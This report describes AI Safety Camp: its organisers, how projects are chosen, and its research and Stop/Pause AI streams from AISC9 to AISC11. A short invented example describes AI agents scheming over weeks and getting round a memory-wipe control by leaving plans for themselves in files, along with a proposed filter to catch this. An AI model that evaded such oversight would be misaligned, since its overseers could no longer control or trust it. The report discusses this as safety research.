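# AI Safety Camp's openness to unorthodox research and to projects for stopping AI

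## What is AI Safety Camp, and which of its projects are unorthodox?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit online program in which small volunteer teams work part-time, for about three months, on projects meant to reduce the danger from advanced AI. AI safety covers research and policy work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers call such a system "aligned" if it reliably does what humans want, and they disagree about how hard that is to achieve. The camp began in 2017, according to Linsefors, one of its organisers. In their call for AISC11, the early 2026 edition, the organisers said they aim to make sure that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all". Because of the second half of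 that aim, the camp hosts campaigns against building certain kinds of AI as well as research.

Newcomers first see AI Safety Camp as a list of projects. Under the timetable in AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the organisers posted the accepted proposals on November 1, 2025, and applications closed on November 23. People could apply to particular projects, or to all of them with one generic form. The work ran from January 12 to April 19, after an opening weekend, and each team member committed to 10 hours a week plus a weekly meeting. Participants can fit this around a degree or a day job, which AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* for an earlier edition presents as a selling point. At the end, the teams gave short talks at an online "unconference", where anyone can add a session to the schedule. The program in AI Safety Camp's *MAISU 2026* ranged from advocacy to the mathematics of agents.

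The project lead (called the "research lead" in earlier editions) is the most important person in each team. Leads propose the project, interview applicants, choose the team and direct the work, and the organisers require them to put in 10 hours a week. They don't have to be senior, and they can propose someone else's idea if they understand it and cite its source. AISC takes any proposal that clears a minimum standard. The central requirement is a plausible theory of change, which is a stated chain of steps by which the project's success would reduce the danger from AI. By contrast, MATS admits a small share of its applicants and pairs them with established mentors, while the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship pays its fellows and brings them to Cambridge for ten weeks.

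Remmelt Ellen and Robert Kralisch now run AI Safety Camp. Ellen, who helped launch the first edition, coordinates the camp's Stop/Pause AI projects, which aim to slow, pause or end the development of dangerous AI. Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher with a background in cognitive science, evaluates and supports the technical and conceptual projects. Linda Linsefors, who initiated the camp and describes herself as a physicist and an AI safety researcher and organiser, stepped back to an advisory role before AISC11.

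AI Safety Camp is a large program for so few staff. AISC9, in early 2024, began with 130 participants in 26 projects, by the organisers' count. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors gave a total of 159 participants and noted that she and Ellen had run the

camp by themselves. Ellen reported in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* that AISC10, in early 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects. AISC11 had 27 public projects, a drop that probably has more to do with money than with demand. Ellen had told donors that $40,000 would pay for 25 projects and $70,000 for 35, and the fundraiser brought in $45,115.

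Most public information about AISC12 comes from another fundraiser. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked in January 2026 for at least $20,000 and ideally $90,000, which a matching offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund could double. The organisers want to incubate more projects in areas they consider neglected, "particularly for slowing down AI development". They also intend to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously when people apply. If the edition follows the usual calendar, it will run from January to April 2027.

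### What counts as mainstream

Calling a project unorthodox only means something against a picture of the orthodox. One such picture comes from a workshop that the research nonprofit FAR.AI held in London in March 2026 for more than 200 researchers, policymakers and practitioners. As the summary in *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) has it, the program spanned four areas:

- Interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations inside a model produce its answers.
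- Scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided.
- Evaluations, or tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies.
- Governance, the rules, standards and institutions around the technology.

The three tracks of the Cambridge fellowship (AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety) cover mostly the same topics. One workshop and one fellowship don't represent the whole field, and their organisers have their own preferences. Still, it would be surprising if a major funder thought any of the four areas didn't belong, so "mainstream" here means those four.

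Most of the camp's projects fall within or near this area. Ellen estimated that the 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five stop/pause projects and roughly five times as many of other kinds, and said that most of the camp's projects were in theoretical or applied safety.

A project is unorthodox if most established AI safety funders and researchers do not share or do not support its main assumption or method. A project can meet this definition in either of two distinct ways.

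First, a project can be unorthodox in its assumptions, which the organisers openly say vary widely. At one end of the range that AI Safety Camp sets out for applicants, aligning an AI with some human is not too hard, so what remains is to align it with everybody and prevent misuse. At the other end, "Aligning fully autonomous AI to stay safe is literally impossible", and the only sensible course is to make sure nobody builds it. The organisers add another position, that the field doesn't yet know what it is doing and should go back to basic research. Each position makes different work look worthwhile. If alignment is impossible in principle, a better oversight technique gains some time at most, and at worst it makes a doomed product look safe.

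The second way a project can be unorthodox is in the kind of activity it involves. An advocacy project aims to change what the public, companies, courts or lawmakers do, rather than to find something out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the AI safety movement historically preferred an "inside game", working mostly behind the scenes. Groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI departed from this by taking the argument to the public. Litigation is also a departure, and AISC9 included a project on copyright lawsuits. Someone with standard views on AI risk can still conclude that a court case will do more good than another paper.

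### Four projects on two axes

Four entries from the AI Safety Camp announcement of AISC11 show how the two departures combine.

| | Research | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely shared assumptions** | Konstantinos Krampis: finding recurring circuits in language models | Dr Waku: short videos on loss of control |
| **Disputed assumptions** | Sahil: "AI 2037" | Yakko: organising for Stop AI |

Krampis's interpretability project is mainstream in both respects. It builds on attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which internal features of a language model contributed to a particular output. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a method for drawing them, and the public platform Neuronpedia offers a tool that follows it. Each graph covers a single prompt, and nobody can read thousands of them by hand. Krampis proposed having AI agents collect graphs for many kinds of prompt,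 such as factual recall and arithmetic, filter out the noise and search for recurring patterns. The team would then alter those patterns inside the model to test whether they cause the behaviour.

"AI 2037", led by Sahil with two co-leads, is also a research project, but it starts from a claim that few people in the field make. It claims that AI will struggle to have "integrity" in its thinking, its execution of tasks and its physical embodiment, similar to how language models keep making silly errors despite impressive scores. Sahil allows that this may persist, at least for a while, even as AI systems become more intelligent, efficient and agentic. This makes the claim compatible with recent progress, but it also makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it. Groundless Alignment, which presents the project alongside two other tracks at the camp, pairs it with a design project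 for a period in which AI is cheap and fast "yet still only moderately intelligent", which will seem an odd period to plan for to anyone who expects superhuman systems soon.

Dr Waku, who already made long videos about AI safety, proposed a YouTube channel of short videos about the danger of losing control of AI. Each team member would contribute at least one script, and the first target was 1,000 subscribers. Loss of control is one of the most common concerns in the field, but the project is unusual because its product is public persuasion. The usual questions about a research project, such as whether the method is sound and whether the result would replicate, mostly don't apply.

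The Stop AI project, whose lead goes by Yakko, departs on both counts. Stop AI is an activist group that demands a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, and the project sought organisers to mobilise their communities for nonviolent resistance. According to its proposal, no experiment done before building ASI could show that it will stay safe forever, and nobody will be able to shut it down once it exists, so people have to assume that the problem of controlling it has no solution. This reasoning is coherent as a rule of caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, since a lack of proof that something can be done is not proof that it can't. The proposal therefore also relies on the most disputed idea associated with the camp, that control sufficient for lasting safety is beyond theoretical limits.

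Not every project sits neatly in one box. Will Petillo's AISC11 team set out to build a model of the feedback loops that could lead to an international treaty pausing AI development. The camp grouped it with the campaigns, and its intended users include PauseAI, but the work is research, and Petillo's summary expressly declines to assume that such a treaty is the best option. So a Stop/Pause AI project need not be advocacy. Nor does all advocacy aim at stopping AI. Jonathan Kallay, in the same edition, asked whether protesting for bans was really the only way to deal with AI companies, and proposed to strengthen consumers' leverage over them instead, starting with scorecards. (His call for team members excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", which must have narrowed the field at a program whose announcements go out on the rationalist forum LessWrong.)

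### Slowing, pausing and banning

People often treat these three demands as one, and the camp's own label of "Stop/Pause" adds to the confusion. The demands differ in whether work on more powerful AI continues and in what, if anything, would let it resume.

Slowing AI means development continues at a lower rate, so nobody has to define a condition for restarting it. Pausing means work above some level of capability halts, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met, such as a convincing demonstration that the next generation of systems is safe. A pause needs a capability limit that everyone can identify and a way to check that nobody has exceeded it. A permanent ban has no planned end, but it can be narrow. Stop AI's demand, for example, concerns superintelligence and would not by itself outlaw today's chatbots.

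The distinction has been around for a while. The LessWrong index of posts called *Slowing Down AI* includes Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from December 2022, and *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, from April 2023, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing writers on the danger. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports the same spread of opinion at an October 2026 picnic in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. One guest supports international cooperation to slow the race, and another wants a complete stop to advanced AI development. A third would let the companies continue under heavy regulation and make them liable for harm, "like people who are managing dangerous animals".

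Whether a slowdown, a pause or a permanent ban makes sense depends largely on what one believes about alignment. A slowdown or a pause gives researchers more time, which helps if the problem is solvable. If no amount of time would be enough, a pause only postpones the disaster, and a permanent ban is the consistent position. The camp's organisers have included people with each view. In the discussion under the camp's funding appeal for 2024, Linsefors wrote that she thinks alignment is probably technically possible but needs more time, and that she supports projects to slow or stop AI as long as their side effects aren't too bad. Ellen believes that no one can make AGI safe, but he opened his part of the program to people who merely think the field is not on track, or who object to the harm companies are already doing, so participants in Stop/Pause projects don't have to share his view.

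Slowing AI development has since become much more respectable, so a camp project that argued for it in 2024 was further from the mainstream than the same project would be today. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in August 2026 that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for control over the pace of development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on companies to "pace the frontier" together, while noting that this could breach antitrust law without a government waiver. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that on October 3 more than 60 well-known online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. There is no comparable sign that company heads or their staff are coming to support a permanent ban.

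## How does a project get accepted?

Someone who wants to lead an AI Safety Camp project sends in a draft proposal, discusses it with an organiser, revises it, and gets a decision on the revised version. The camp has worked this way only since AISC8, in 2023. In the first five editions, according to Linsefors in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, the organisers first admitted people, who then brainstormed ideas and formed teams. In some teams, the members' goals turned out to match only superficially, and she calls the process "kind of a mess". Asking leads to propose projects in advance gave each team a direction from the start and let the organisers accept or refuse individual projects.

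For AISC11, the procedure had four steps:

1. By September 28, 2025, the lead submitted a proposal on the camp's template. A lead could submit two proposals but run only one project.
2. The organiser whose ideas came closest to the proposal worked on it with the lead, mainly through comments on the document. The organisers guaranteed at least one individual call to everyone who applied on time. They also planned to ask former leads and a handful of other trusted people for feedback.
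3. By October 19, the lead submitted a refined version. The organisers judged this version only.
4. By December 21, the leads of accepted projects chose their teams.

AI Safety Camp's template asks leads to write for a potential teammate. In a copy that seems to date from AISC10, the camp asks for a short summary, followed by a longer part covering the theory of change, the assumptions about AGI or human society behind it, the first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. Leads must also say what the team will have produced by the end. The final version goes on the camp's website, so anyone can check what an accepted lead promised.

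A weak first draft doesn't necessarily hurt a lead who can fix it in three weeks, but it makes more work for the organisers. After AISC9, AI Safety Camp described individual feedback on every proposal as the biggest bottleneck in its system and asked for volunteers to help with it.

### The four criteria

The organisers look first at a project's theory of change. One proposal in AI Safety Camp's list for AISC11 was for tools that would let social scientists and other non-engineers test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its stated theory of change was that more kinds of expert would take part, the tests would mature, safety decisions would improve, and the risk from AGI would fall. Any of these steps could fail. For instance, better tests don't help if a company ignores the results. The organisers want the steps to make sense, but they don't require evidence that each one will happen.

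The plan has to be one that a remote team could carry out in three months. Leads with very ambitious ideas may need to pick a smaller sub-goal. It is less clear how fixed the plan has to be. Linsefors had warned leads against letting their teams decide what to do, and wrote that she would want higher requirements for leads who planned to do so. But AISC11 accepted a project by Jonathan Kallay, on consumers' leverage over AI companies, whose summary in *AI Safety Camp 11* left the actual plan for the participants to negotiate.

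Downside risk is the harm a project could do, for example by speeding up AI capabilities or discrediting AI safety work. Under the camp's template, a project has no downside risk if the worst realistic outcome is that nothing gets done. This fits experiments better than campaigns, since a clumsy campaign can turn people against its cause. The most common worry is about capabilities, and the organisers refuse a project if they think it will enhance capabilities more than safety. Read literally, this means a project could help capabilities somewhat and still pass. Ellen described a stricter rule in the fundraiser for AISC11, where he told donors that the camp declines projects that enable capability work. The two rules can give different results for borderline projects, because a good deal of safety research also makes models more useful. In the comments on the fundraiser, Linsefors called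 possible harm "the one point we're most strict on". But nobody can measure a project's effects on capabilities and safety from a proposal, so the decision depends on an organiser's judgement.

Finally, the organisers judge the lead's skills, commitment and available time. They will promote the project and help recruit strangers to it, so they want to know the lead won't let the team down.

### Who may lead

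The requirements for leads differ between research and campaigns. A research lead needs some research experience. One year of a PhD is enough, as is a research internship at an AI safety organisation or completing a program such as MATS or AI Safety Camp itself. So someone can join a team one year and lead one the next. Tristan Williams, a former lead, commented under Ellen's fundraiser that he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, another AI safety research program. AI Safety Camp gave his project a chance because the organisers judged the application largely on the idea.

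To run a project for stopping harmful AI development, a lead must already have overseen work in the same area, or submit a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have. For example, the organisers say that a project to organise tech workers to build collective bargaining power requires experience in that kind of organising. The AISC10 call had asked every lead for research experience, so the separate rule for campaigns was new in AISC11. The change makes sense, since research training does little to prepare someone to run a protest.

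The written rule is also stricter for campaigns, since having taken part in a research program is enough but having taken part in a campaign is not. The option of recruiting experienced teammates makes the rule much less strict in practice, because those teammates are still only planned when the decision is made.

### A minimum standard instead of a ranking

AI Safety Camp accepts every proposal that meets its minimum standard, so a proposal's chances don't depend on who else applies, as they would in a program that ranks applicants for a fixed number of places. If 31 proposals arrived and 19 were good enough, the camp would take all 19, while a program with ten places would turn away nine of them. If only four were good enough, the camp would run a small edition, while the ten-place program would have to lower its expectations or leave places empty.

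Linsefors told Ellen's donors that projects "have not had to compete against each other" because the format scales easily. Leads bring their own ideas and select their own teams, which leaves less for the organisers to do. If more good proposals arrived than two people could handle, someone would have to choose between them. AISC11 doesn't seem to have reached that point, since the camp listed two more projects than its fundraiser had paid for.

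To meet the standard, a theory of change must hold under "reasonable and self consistent assumptions", as Linsefors put it in the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The organiser doesn't have to believe those assumptions. For example, Joel Christoph's AISC11 project set out to simulate a market in permits for large AI training runs, with patchy monitoring and companies that might misreport. The results would help only if governments decided to limit such runs. An organiser who doubts they will can still accept the project, because the results would help if they did. A proposal that treated alignment as impossible but offered a training method to keep AGI aligned forever would fail whatever the organiser believed, because it would contradict itself.

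Self-consistency is fairly easy to check. Most of the judgement lies in deciding what is "reasonable", and Linsefors was permissive about that. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, she described her approach as "lets try everything", because the solution to alignment may well be something no one has thought of yet. She did filter hard for whether leads had a theory of change at all, meaning that they had thought about the danger from AI and why their plan could make a difference. She discussed this with every lead whose project she accepted. Ellen also warned donors that the camp may accept proposals the organisers "don't yet think are a priority", if the leads use the feedback and put time into guiding their teammates.

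Chris Leong, a 2020 participant who later led a project on wise AI advisers, wanted more filtering. Leong argued in a comment under Ellen's fundraiser that the camp expected too much of people new to the field by letting them decide which directions are worth pursuing, and that insisting on a strong theory of impact would teach them how to think about the question. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires a theory of impact that makes sense. That is a lower standard than Leong's, because a project can meet it with a weak theory in which every step is possible but few are likely.

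### One organiser is enough

Each organiser can accept projects without the others' agreement. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors explained that she and Ellen disagreed about alignment, so they split the camp into two streams and each accepted projects into their own. The split remained after Linsefors stopped organising, and Kralisch now runs the research stream.

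A proposal therefore needs just one sympathetic organiser. If the organisers had to agree, they could run only projects that made sense both to someone who believes AGI can never be safe and to someone who works on making it safe, which would rule out a fair part of the current list. Acceptance means that one organiser thought the project was worth a try, not that the camp as a whole endorses it.

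In practice a lead has little choice of organiser. According to Linsefors, Ellen is interested only in projects that aim to stop AI progress, so if Kralisch turns down a technical proposal, probably no other organiser will take it. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen wrote that he takes projects that are "well-scoped around an aim to robustly help pause/stop AI" and considerate of other communities' concerns. This is narrower than trying everything, although leads can have very different reasons for wanting to pause or stop AI.

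Independent acceptance is hardest to defend when a project might cause harm, because one organiser could accept a project that the other considers dangerous. Outside commenters make this less likely, but the call for leads mentions only their feedback, not a veto. Ellen, who usually judges Stop/Pause proposals, also proposed and led an AISC11 project himself, a writers' circle for critiques of AI companies.

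### How many get in

According to AI Safety Camp's page on a donation site, Kralisch evaluated 31 proposals for "the upcoming edition" and accepted 19 (61%), while the number of Stop/Pause projects doubled to 10. The organisers didn't number the edition, but it must be AISC11, because the camp had run ten editions by then and Linsefors, who helped to organise the tenth, had left.

An acceptance rate of 61% sounds lenient, and it comes after weeks of help with the proposals, but twelve still didn't get in. The rate covers only Kralisch's side, because the camp gave no number for the Stop/Pause proposals that Ellen turned down. It may be easier to get a project accepted than to get onto a team. The leads picked 192 of 420 applicants for AISC10, or 46%, by Linsefors's count.

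19 and 10 make 29, two more than the 27 projects on the AISC11 website. The camp calls those 27 its "public projects", which suggests that two more ran without a listing. Alternatively, leads could have withdrawn between acceptance and publication.

The figure of 10 is harder to match to the list. AI Safety Camp's website lists only five projects under the heading "Let's not build what we can't control". It lists another five under the next heading, which is about wiser decisions on AI by the people it affects. These include Christoph's permit market, Kallay's consumer project and a study of the emotional risks of chatbots. If the organisers counted both groups, the total is 10, and the two missing projects were Kralisch's. "Stop/Pause" would then cover some work that few people would recognise as an attempt to stop AI.

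### A borderline proposal

An invented example shows how the criteria work together. Mara, a second-year PhD student in neuroscience, thinks that AI agents become dangerous once they can remember, because sustained deception requires long-term memory. She proposes to build an agent that wipes its memory every hour and saves useful results in files. Hardly any researchers share her premise.

Mara's theory of change is that an agent that can't carry a plan from one hour to the next can't scheme for weeks, so the danger falls if companies adopt her design. Kralisch, who would handle the proposal, needn't agree that memory matters this much. But the draft contradicts itself, because an agent that can write files can leave itself a plan. After the call, Mara changes the project to address this problem. Her team will now test whether agents pass plans to themselves through files, and whether a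 filter can stop them. The change also makes the project feasible in three months of part-time work, because the team will test an existing model instead of building a whole agent.

Mara's draft also proposes developing a better way to compress an hour's work into short notes, to keep the forgetful agent useful. But any company could use that method to make its agents work for longer, without adopting the memory wipe. The organisers would probably conclude that it does more for capabilities than for safety, so she drops it. Her PhD year qualifies her as a lead even though it isn't in AI, and she lists experience with language-model agents among the skills she needs on the team.

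Mara's refined proposal would probably be accepted, though the project may still be unlikely to prove useful, because companies may never want forgetful agents. If proposals were ranked against each other, a solid one on an established topic would likely take her place, but at AI Safety Camp the other proposal doesn't affect her chances. If she wanted to campaign for a law against agents with long memories instead, her PhD would matter little, and the organisers would want to know who on the team had run a campaign before.

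### What is due to change for AISC12

In its fundraiser for AISC12, AI Safety Camp promised "more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions". The organisers had already asked donors for money while preparing AISC11 so that they could guide applicants to examine their core assumptions, partly in the hope that participants would develop stronger research intuitions.

Leads already write their assumptions down in the template, so the effect depends on what the organisers do with them. If Kralisch only asks harder questions on the calls, the proposals improve but the standard for acceptance stays the same. If he starts to refuse projects whose assumptions are coherent but unlikely, the standard rises, and a project like Mara's would be among the first refused. That would depart from Linsefors's approach, which was to avoid top-down curation. The promise concerns research, so it is unclear whether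 Ellen will press campaigners equally hard on their assumptions. Either change takes time from people who are already the bottleneck, and the organisers planned to look for an additional colleague only if they reached the fundraiser's upper tier of $126,000 to $180,000.

The organisers don't appear to have published a call for AISC12 leads as of early October 2026, so it isn't yet clear whether they have kept the promise. The deadlines for AISC10 and AISC11 both fell in late September, and on the same schedule selection would be under way by now. The latest published criteria, those for AISC11, had changed little from the year before, when *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* included the same question for leads about theory of change, word for word.

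## Why does the camp run projects to stop or pause AI, and what have they done?

Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors both wanted AI Safety Camp to host Stop/Pause AI projects. Ellen thinks nobody can make AGI safe, while Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible with more time, but slower development is better on either view.

### Different reasons, same projects

Ellen has reasons for these projects besides his most disputed belief, that control of AGI has fundamental limits. In the discussion under AI Safety Camp's January 2024 fundraising appeal, he wrote that after three years of thinking about it, he also believed that the field isn't on track and that companies are already doing harm. He welcomes both of these milder views in his part of the program. Someone who rejects the argument for fundamental limits can still support his projects for the other two reasons.

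Ellen also distrusts much safety research. He told donors that he worries about projects that assume large machine learning systems are simple to make safe. If alumni promote solutions from such projects or sell them to companies, they may support safety-washing, the use of safety research to make a dangerous product or company look safe. He even told donors that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and called this a reason not to donate to the camp.

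Linsefors explained her position in the comments under Ellen's fundraiser. She supports all the Stop/Pause projects, because alignment doesn't look likely to be solved in time and "too few people are speaking up". She wants the work to polarise people as little as possible. She also agrees with Ellen that much of the AI safety community is too friendly with the leading AI companies. But she thinks some people should keep trying to solve alignment while others try to slow AI down.

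If a treaty delayed AGI by ten years, Linsefors would hope that researchers solved alignment in that time. Ellen would expect them to fail, but he would have ten years to persuade governments to make the delay permanent. They would disagree about how much alignment research to fund during the delay and what to do afterwards, but neither disagreement affects whether a volunteer team should work towards the treaty now.

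The case depends on delay being good, which not everyone accepts. Austin Chen, who donated $1,000 to the AISC11 fundraiser, was reluctant to give much more, partly because of the Stop/Pause work. He disliked the polarisation and said that, if he had to choose a side, he might well decide that getting AGI sooner would be good. Ellen replied that even people who expect a solution to alignment should want to buy time. That is a good answer to someone who fears an AI catastrophe and has hopes for alignment research, but a weak one to someone who thinks the benefits of early AGI outweigh the danger, since for that person the lost time is the main harm.

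Linsefors's claim that too few people are speaking up is now only partly true. Many employees at AI companies have since called for a slower pace, but small campaign groups still say they lack money and volunteers. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to do such advocacy full-time and founded a group for it, so Gates isn't a neutral source.

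### Why the organisers split the program

One organiser was willing to host her co-organiser's Stop/Pause projects, but he was interested only in stopping AI, so requiring both organisers' approval would have blocked most of her projects. Splitting the camp into separate streams therefore mainly protected the technical research.

Linsefors explained the arrangement in January 2024, when AISC9 had just started, and said "the last AISC" had been split this way. She could have meant AISC8, in 2023, or AISC9 itself, whose projects she went on to discuss. Ellen's area in AISC9 was called "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI" and had four projects.

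| Edition | Stop/Pause projects | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| AISC8 (2023) | Unknown | Possibly the first edition with separate streams |
| AISC9 (2024) | 4 | Listed in Ellen's area; he later estimated about five |
| AISC10 (2025) | About 5 | Ellen's estimate; the list also opened with five |
| AISC11 (2026) | 10 | The organisers' count |
| AISC12 (2027) | Not yet known | The organisers want more of them |

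Stop/Pause projects appear to have grown rapidly, from four at AISC9 (15% of projects) to perhaps ten at AISC11 (about a third). Some of that growth may come from a broader label, because the organisers probably counted five projects on wiser decision-making. Without those five, AISC11 had no more Stop/Pause projects than AISC10.

The organisers have tried to expand the stream. Linsefors suggested listing these projects first on the website to give them "an extra signal boost", and the announcements of AISC10 and AISC11 both open with them. Newcomers reading from the top see a campaign before any interpretability research, although most of the list is research. Donors have helped too. AI Safety Camp reported that two donors had given a total of $15,000 for Stop/Pause projects, out of $20,000 raised through a fundraising page. The camp doesn't seem to have published a list of AISC12 projects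 yet.

In August 2024, before AISC10, Ellen publicly invited four kinds of proposal, and gave an example of each:

- Research into an underexplored reason for restricting AI, such as a planned project to formalise the claim that nobody could contain AGI.
- Engineering that shows how current models are already unsafe, or that defines the limited purpose for which a model could be comprehensively safe. His example was an AISC9 project on design domains.
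- Outreach through continued discussion with a particular group that has reason to be concerned, as in the AISC9 project on messages to Congress.
- Direct action that exposes the mass violation of a civil right and offers legal means to restrict AI companies. Here he pointed to a policy paper from AISC9.

Ellen uses "direct action", a term usually associated with blockades and occupations, to cover work that a lawyer could do at a desk, such as a policy paper. He hoped more broadly for an alliance of artists and privacy advocates who object to companies taking people's data, workers who object to shoddy automation, and people in the countryside who object to polluting data centres. He wanted projects that took these concerns seriously, so a project can belong in his stream without mentioning AGI.

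### AISC9: design limits, journalism, lawsuits and letters

The four AISC9 projects had little in common except that each might make it harder for companies to expand AI without restraint. One concerned operational design domains, a term familiar from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which engineers intend the car to work, such as on certain streets, below a certain speed and in dry weather. The maker doesn't claim that the car is safe outside those conditions.

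A general-purpose language model has no such boundary. People may use the same model to draft a school essay and to ask about chest pain, and no company can test every use that people will find for it. The AISC9 team wanted to specify the domain that a model is designed for. Engineers could properly test a model that, for instance, summarises discharge letters in English for hospital doctors who check every summary. If regulators required a specified domain for every model, companies could no longer release a system for nearly everything and discover the failures afterwards.

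This explains why an engineering project was grouped with attempts to stop AI. Ellen complains that safety-washing lets companies avoid "actually scoping their development of systems to be safe". A duty to specify a domain would restrict how general a model may be, but a very capable narrow system could still pass. Companies would also have a strong incentive to declare the widest domain they could get away with.

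Another team worked on journalism about the misuse of AI. Ellen later presented donors with a list of papers, grants and new organisations as the camp's track record, but neither this project nor the one on design domains appears on it. The two teams may have produced work that didn't fit such a list, such as articles or engineering notes, but this report can describe only their aims.

#### From lawsuits to data disclosure

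The litigation project set out to help creators take legal action over companies' use of their work to train AI models. Before a court considers whether that use is lawful, creators have to show that it happened, which is difficult because companies usually keep their training data secret.

The camp's work on data disclosure dealt with this obstacle. It probably grew out of the litigation project, since no other project in Ellen's area covers a similar subject. Marcel Mir, who joined the work straight after a law degree, described it in a comment under Ellen's fundraiser. The team began with what he called the "humble work" of designing a simple technical way to meet a transparency requirement in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The requirement makes companies disclose information about their training data, partly to help copyright holders. Mir had written his thesis on transparency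 problems in the draft Act, and his job was to fit the design to European copyright and data protection law.

In the summer of 2024, the team submitted its proposal to a consultation by the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Mir said artists' organisations took an interest. Around the end of that year, he was pressing for the team's solution and was still in contact with people in the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice, which tells companies how they can comply with the Act. The project also received a $10,000 grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

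Anyone can respond to a public consultation, so submitting a response shows effort more than influence. Mir doesn't say that the AI Office adopted any of the response. Still, part-time volunteers wrote a specific proposal for one legal duty and submitted it while officials were deciding how that duty would work. Mir then took a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, and called the camp his "gate into AI governance".

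Disclosure would probably have only a small effect on the pace of AI. It would make lawsuits easier to bring, and those might make training more expensive or force companies to ask for permission. But a rich company could buy licences, and disclosure alone would not stop anyone from building a more powerful model. The clearest benefit goes to creators, which Ellen would count in favour of disclosure.

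#### Do letters to Congress work?

Tristan Williams led a team that assessed campaigns to send messages to members of the US Congress. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, an index of posts connected with the camp, lists the team's report under March 7, 2024, about seven weeks before Linsefors announced that AISC9 had ended. Its title is a question about whether constituents can influence policy by contacting their legislator. This matters to a small movement because writing a letter is one of the few things any supporter can do.

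Some evidence on the same question comes from PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for an international pause on the most advanced AI systems. Will Petillo, who led the group's onboarding of new members, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes in May 2025 that a PauseAI lobbyist in Washington had found that policymakers from both parties tended to agree with him but then did very little. When the lobbyist asked what it would take for them to lead on the issue, they said they needed to know that their constituents supported them. One politician said that receiving ten letters within a week from constituents who wanted AI slowed down would change what he or she was prepared to do. Petillo heard a similar number from a state-level representative.

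At ten letters per member, reaching all 435 members of the House of Representatives would take 4,350 letters, which even a small group could manage. But ten letters seem more likely to get a politician to consider an unfamiliar subject than to secure a vote against powerful companies, which would take much more. If ten letters were enough to change a member's vote, ten from the other side should be enough to reverse it. The claim that ten are enough also comes second-hand from a campaigner, the politicians had made no specific promise, and a politician can tell a friendly lobbyist that a few letters would help without committing to anything.

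Williams counted what happened to the team as part of the project's result. He reported that two members who had been "quite interested" in AI safety went on to make it their focus, and that at least one of them gave the project significant credit for this. He added that he had no idea what would have happened without it.

### AISC10: five plans, three reported results

The AISC10 project list, announced in October 2024, opened with five projects to stop or pause AI. AI Safety Camp marked two of them, a white paper on pausing large training runs and a mobilisation campaign for Stop AI, as needing a project lead before they could go ahead. In September 2025, AI Safety Camp reported the edition's outputs, with three projects under "Stop/Pause AI".

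| Planned project | Lead in October 2024 | In the published outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing PauseAI | Chris Gerrby | Yes |
| PauseAI lobbying and communication | Felix De Simone | No |
| Course on gaps in AI law | Marcel Mir Teijeiro | Yes |
| White paper on a training pause | None | No |
| Stop AI mobilisation | None | Probably, in a different form |

The project Growing PauseAI was meant to give PauseAI a strategy for finding more volunteers, donors and protesters within six to twelve months. PauseAI had no comprehensive plan for this and didn't know where to put its resources. Gerrby proposed to study tactics that had made other movements grow quickly, compare them with what PauseAI was already doing, and write guides for the people who run it. Five people took part. According to the one-sentence published summary, the project "explored multiple avenues of scaling the PauseAI movement".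 The summary gives no membership figures and doesn't mention whether PauseAI adopted a strategy.

De Simone's project had two tracks, one on how to lobby in countries outside the US and another on how to talk to strangers in person about the need for a pause. It is missing from the outputs, but not because it lacked a lead, since it had one from the start. The team may never have formed, or it may have worked without reporting anything. The lobbying went on anyway, judging by Petillo's story, in which PauseAI's lobbyist is called Felix and is presumably De Simone.

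Mir, who had worked on data disclosure the year before, returned as a project lead. He planned a course on how AI exposes gaps in copyright, privacy and liability law. The team narrowed this to a modular course on AI in high-stakes sectors, with proposals for who should be responsible when something goes wrong. They assumed that companies will deploy AI less recklessly if they know they will have to pay for the damage. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty hiring tool or a bad medical recommendation, but much weaker for the disasters that worry the rest of the stream, because no company could pay for them and, in the worst case, no one would survive to bring a claim.

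#### The white paper that lacked a lead

The white paper was the most direct attempt in any edition to work out how a pause would operate. It was to set out a framework for a global pause on training runs larger than the one that produced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The team would have looked for policies that could restrict such runs and for choke points in the supply of AI chips. The paper was meant for officials at the international AI safety summits.

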